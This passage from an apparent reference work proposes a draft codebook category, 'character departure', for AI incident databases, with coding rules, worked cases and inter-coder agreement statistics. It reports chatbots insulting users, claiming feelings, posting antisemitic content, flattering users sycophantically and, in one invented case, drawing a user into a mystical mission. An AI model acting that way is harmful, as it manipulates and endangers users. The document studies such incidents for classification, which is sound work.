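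There is a reasonable case for using free text alone. Persona research is new, and the developers of Bing Chat, ChatGPT and Grok have reported no persona readings from their incidents. GMF already has a comment box, and Paeth and colleagues value text snippets and coders' written reasons because public reports are often incomplete. Programs can also sort free text later. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract organisations' responses from news articles about AI incidents and label them, yielding 6,893 labelled records.

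But a program can sort only what someone wrote down, and unless prompted, most coders would leave out details such as the layer or the baseline. Free text doesn't prevent unsupported claims either, since "unintended persona" appears in the free-text description of Bing Chat.

The best of these designs is the attached field, with a comment box beside it and a separate field for the upstream cause. This lets a coder describe the event immediately and add a mechanism later if evidence for one turns up.

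### A draft codebook entry

The entry below is this reference's own proposal, which no database has adopted and no coders have tried. Its inclusion and exclusion rules follow the pattern of those in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), a study of the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Each of the study's 28 codes has examples and a description of what to include and exclude.

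| Field | What the coder enters |
|---|---|
| Category | Character departure |
| Definition | A chatbot's manner, claimed identity or apparent values depart from its intended character, and somebody alleges harm or near-harm |
| Include | Hostility towards users; claims to be conscious or to be somebody else; mystical or grandiose claims about itself or the user; flattery well beyond its usual manner |
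| Exclude | Gibberish; factual errors made in the usual manner; an offensive remark without a wider change of manner; a role the user requested, unless the chatbot continues it after the user stops |
| Intended character | The default assistant or a character set by the developer, with a source |
| Upstream cause | Training, instructions, conversation, outside text (such as search results), other, or unknown; several may apply, each with its own modifier |
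| Persona state | "Known", "potential" or "unknown", with a plain description of the state |
| Measurement used | Method, layer, reading, baseline, neighbouring directions, interventions and controls |
| Model version | The version in the incident and the version measured |
| Evidence source | Who produced the evidence, when, and a supporting quotation |
| Debatable | Yes or no, with a comment |

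The rule about offensive remarks would exclude the case of Luda, the Korean chatbot, unless somebody showed that its whole manner had changed. The rule about requested roles excludes cases where a chatbot plays a villain because the user asked it to.

The "debatable" field comes from Kumar and colleagues, who flagged 113 records in which the AI's role was open to argument. Among the records where an agent had acted, 33% involved real harm. That figure fell only to 32% when they left out the debatable records, and it ranged from 27% to 42% when they resolved every debatable case in whichever direction most lowered or raised it. Anyone counting character incidents could run the same check.

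The modifiers keep the meanings they have in GMF, and the draft sets a minimum for each:

| Modifier | For a persona state | For an upstream cause |
|---|---|---|
| Known | All four tests of a persona state, on the version involved, with published figures | A public comparison with and without the cause, or published figures showing that training rewarded the behaviour |
| Potential | An unusual reading from the version involved, compared with matched conversations; or the same result in several unrelated substitute models given the full conversation and instructions | An explanation from the developer or an investigator that fits the reported facts |
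| Unknown | Anything less | Anything less |

The four tests are whether the state was present, whether it was unusual, whether changing it changed the output, and whether somebody checked rival causes. A reading without an intervention can still justify the label "potential", unless the reading would have been just as high under a rival explanation.

The coder must write "unknown" for the persona state when the only evidence is a transcript, a headline, the chatbot's description of itself, or a developer's statement that cites no measurement. The same applies if nobody can tell which version the investigator measured, or if two sound measurements conflict. A normal reading also leaves the state "unknown", because another direction might have been abnormal. The coder should still record the reading, since it is evidence against the explanation that was tested.

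### Five cases

No real character incident described so far has enough evidence to label the persona state "known", so the last of the five cases is invented. Over 30 turns, a general-purpose chatbot persuades a user that the two of them share a cosmic mission, and the user quits their job. The developer has kept the model, its instructions and the conversation.

Just before the first mystical reply, at turn 18, the model's reading on the Assistant Axis is 2.2. In 200 ordinary conversations about spirituality, readings at the same point average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so this one is 3.5 standard deviations below normal. The developer then reruns the conversation from the beginning, 50 times under each condition:

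| Condition | Reruns with mystical claims, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 44 |
| Reading held at 5.0 | 4 |
| Pushes of the same size in random directions | 41 |
| User's message at turn 17 replaced with a neutral one | 6 |
| Previous model version and instructions | 43 |

The developer publishes these results. Under the draft rules, a coder would record the five cases as follows:

| Case | Character departure | Upstream cause | Persona state |
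|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Yes | Conversation: potential | Unknown |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Instructions: potential, debatable | Unknown |
| GPT-4o's sycophancy, April 2025 | Yes | Training: known | Unknown |
| Goblin metaphors | No, because nobody alleged harm | Would be training: known | Would be unknown |
| Invented case | Yes | Conversation: known | Known: far from the default assistant |

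Bing Chat's insults and claims to have feelings are enough for the coder to assign the output category. Microsoft's two explanations both concern the conversation, so the coder can enter "potential" without choosing between them. The coder can also quote "unintended persona" in the comment box.

Grok is the hardest case to label because xAI published no results from its reruns of the threads. The antisemitic posts stopped when xAI disabled the chatbot, but that would have stopped them whatever the cause. A coder who finds xAI's account convincing could reasonably prefer "known", so the record should carry the "debatable" flag. xAI could settle this by publishing how often the reruns produced hateful posts with and without the old instructions. Grok 4's later "MechaHitler" episode needs its own record, with "outside text" as the upstream cause.

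The public could compare GPT-4o before the update, while the update was live, and after the rollback. That comparison supports labelling the update as a whole a "known" cause, but not any single change within it. In the comment, the coder should name the reward based on users' ratings as a potential contributor. The incident meets the harm requirement because the updated model encouraged anger and impulsive behaviour.

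The goblin metaphors fail that requirement because nobody alleged harm. If somebody had, the reward would be a "known" cause, since OpenAI published figures showing that it favoured creature words, and training makes a model do more of whatever the reward favours. The feedback loop that may have spread the habit would be only a "potential" cause. Of the four real cases, this one has the best-documented upstream cause, but the database would probably not accept it.

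The invented case passes all four tests. Holding the reading at 5.0 never required a push larger than the original drop of 2.8, so the intervention was about the size of the natural change. Even so, the coder should write "far from the default assistant" and not "mystical persona", because the Assistant Axis doesn't identify which character the model adopted.

### Whether two coders would agree

Suppose two coders independently decide whether each of 50 incidents is a character departure. Both say yes to 12 and no to 28. The first coder alone says yes to 6, and the second alone to 4. They agree on 40 of the 50, or 80%.

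Some of that agreement could be luck. The first coder says yes to 36% of the incidents and the second to 32%. If they answered at random at those rates, they would both say yes 0.36 × 0.32 = 11.5% of the time and both say no 0.64 × 0.68 = 43.5% of the time, a total of 55%. Cohen's kappa compares their agreement beyond chance with the most they could have achieved:

κ = (0.80 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) ≈ 0.56

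A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. With only 50 incidents, the 95% range for this result is roughly 0.31 to 0.80, so a pilot this small could not distinguish a poor category from a good one.

Jiao and colleagues use a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Their two coders reached 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes on a sample of 150 incidents. Jiao and colleagues treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional. The gap between the two scores is small, but it fits the view that causes are harder to code than harms.

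Coders can agree well about causes under better conditions. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for the root causes of production incidents. The coders were engineers using a rulebook with only four broad causes, such as infrastructure failures. They probably also had much better information than a news story provides.

Studies of chat messages are closer to character incidents. In Moore and colleagues' study, three raters rated each message and reached an overall kappa of 0.61. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) reports 0.60 for whether a chatbot's message endorsed a delusion. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), on AI security incidents, instead uses the Jaccard index, which does not correct for chance agreement. The index is the number of labels two coders share divided by the number that either used.

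| Source | What people coded | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Root causes of 31 production incidents | Kappa 0.89 |
| Popchanovska and colleagues | Responses to incidents in 300 records | Kappa 0.76 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Harm categories in 150 incidents | Alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Failure modes in the same incidents | Alpha 0.67 |
| Moore and colleagues | 28 codes in 560 chat messages | Kappa 0.61 |
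| *The Dynamics of Delusion* | Delusion endorsed in chatbot messages | Kappa 0.60 |
| *The Dynamics of Delusion* | Delusion endorsed in user messages | Kappa 0.53 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Labels for five security incidents | Jaccard 0.71 |

An overall agreement figure can hide large differences between codes. Agreement among Moore and colleagues' raters was 0.85 for metaphysical themes in chatbot messages and 0.79 for a chatbot's claims to be sentient, but only 0.17 for messages that gave the user or the user's ideas grand significance. In the 20 messages used to test that last code, the three raters never all agreed that it applied, although the written definition excluded ordinary encouragement. The samples are small, but they suggest that coders would find mystical chatbots easier to identify than grandiose ones. The draft's rule on grandiosity needs worked examples before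 anyone relies on it.

Rare labels cause a different problem, which would affect "known" persona states in particular. In Popchanovska and colleagues' sample of 300 records, both annotators applied the label "Conflict of Interest Protections" to one record, one annotator alone applied it to two, the other alone applied it to seven, and neither applied it to the remaining 290. They agreed on 97% of the records, but kappa was 0.17. Anyone testing the draft should therefore publish all four counts for each label, as this study did.

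The coders also have to work separately. A second person reviewed all 487 records in Kumar and colleagues' registry but could see the existing labels, so the researchers sensibly report no agreement figure. Coders should also be able to see the definitions. The annotators in Popchanovska and colleagues' test saw only the category names, so the result measures how consistently people interpret the names rather than how well the written rules work.

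A program could do some of the coding. In that same test, the language model agreed with each annotator (kappa 0.84 and 0.88) more closely than the annotators agreed with each other. Moore and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Their model missed only 8 of the 191 cases that most raters marked positive, but 116 of the 299 cases it marked positive were false alarms. These results suggest that a program could help find possible character departures, provided a person confirms them.

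Existing incidents aren't suitable for testing the persona field, because the right answer would nearly always be "unknown" and coders could agree without reading the rules. It would be better to use invented case files that leave out the evidence for one or more of the four tests. The person who wrote the files would know the right modifier for each, so the exercise would measure accuracy as well as agreement. Measuring agreement alone would miss errors that coders share, such as when both wrongly trust a developer's blog post.

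The results should then guide changes to the definitions. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) reports using alpha to find contentious definitions over nine rounds of coding, with more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. Coders should test each revision on new incidents, since they may remember what they decided about the old ones. Some disagreement will remain. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions, examples and procedures reduced the differences between CSET's coders but did not remove them.

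### The database's own standards

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) sets out seven principles for accepting new taxonomies. The draft can meet three of them more easily than the other four: it covers something that the existing taxonomies don't, it could have an open licence, and its fields could easily have unique identifiers and a machine-readable format.

The policy's standard for scientific rigour calls for a basis in research or substantial industry experience, a documented method, and classifiers with established expertise. Peer review or academic validation is strongly preferred. The persona measurements come from research, but the coding rules are untested. To meet the standard, the draft would need at least one published study of how consistently coders apply them.

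The policy also requires categories to be "specific enough to be clearly applied to AIID data". The output category probably meets this requirement, because coders can apply it to quoted conversations. The persona field meets it much less well, because its value was "unknown" for every real case above. A database could reasonably accept the output category and the upstream cause now, and add the persona field once a few incidents have usable measurements.

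"Latent #10" comes from OpenAI's analysis of its own model, and Anthropic's fellowship programme supported the work on the Assistant Axis. To stay neutral, the draft describes the state in plain words and puts the tool's name in the measurement field, where a rival method could be named just as well.

The counts could still be unfair. Suppose one company publishes readings for 10 incidents, 4 of which qualify as "known", while another has 30 incidents and publishes nothing. A chart of known persona states would show 4 for the first company and 0 for the second, which makes the more open company look worse. Any such chart should also show the number of unknowns.

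Maintenance may be the most serious obstacle. The policy favours organisations that will keep clarifying their taxonomy and applying it to new incidents, and taxonomies that coders have already applied across the relevant incidents. No such organisation maintains the draft, and even CSET eventually stopped coding incidents. The work would be more manageable if ordinary coders handled the output category and the upstream cause, and a specialist reviewed the persona field only when somebody submitted a measurement. For now, very few records would need that review.

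### Changing the category later

A category based on research from 2025 and 2026 may become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods written before transformers would now put most incidents under "other", but that constantly revising a taxonomy makes it hard to compare one year with another.

The draft reduces this risk by recording observations separately from interpretations. If researchers decide that emergent misalignment comes from a model losing its ability to keep characters apart, rather than from a toxic character taking over, the description in the persona field may have to change. The recorded reading, layer, baseline and model version would still be correct. The record that a chatbot insulted its users would be correct even if researchers gave up on the idea of personas.

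Each label should also include the version of the rules the coder used. Kumar and colleagues give every record a permanent identifier that they never reassign, and they keep a versioned table linking their records to an outside list of security risks. They mark codes added by rule separately from codes assigned by people. The same practice would let a database's maintainers apply new persona rules to old records without erasing the original decisions.

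When categories change, a table can link the old ones to the new. Popchanovska and colleagues expanded an existing taxonomy from 23 subcategories to 32 and published a table matching each of the nine additions to its closest predecessors. They kept the original 23, so older counts still match a current subcategory. Comparisons can still go wrong, because coders may put cases in a new subcategory that they would once have put in an old one.

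To measure that effect, coders should apply both versions to the same sample. Suppose they find 20 character departures in 100 incidents under the old rules and 30 under the new ones. If the yearly share rises from 20% to 30% when the new rules come in, the change of definition could account for the whole increase. Without the double-coded sample, a reader might conclude that chatbots had become less stable.
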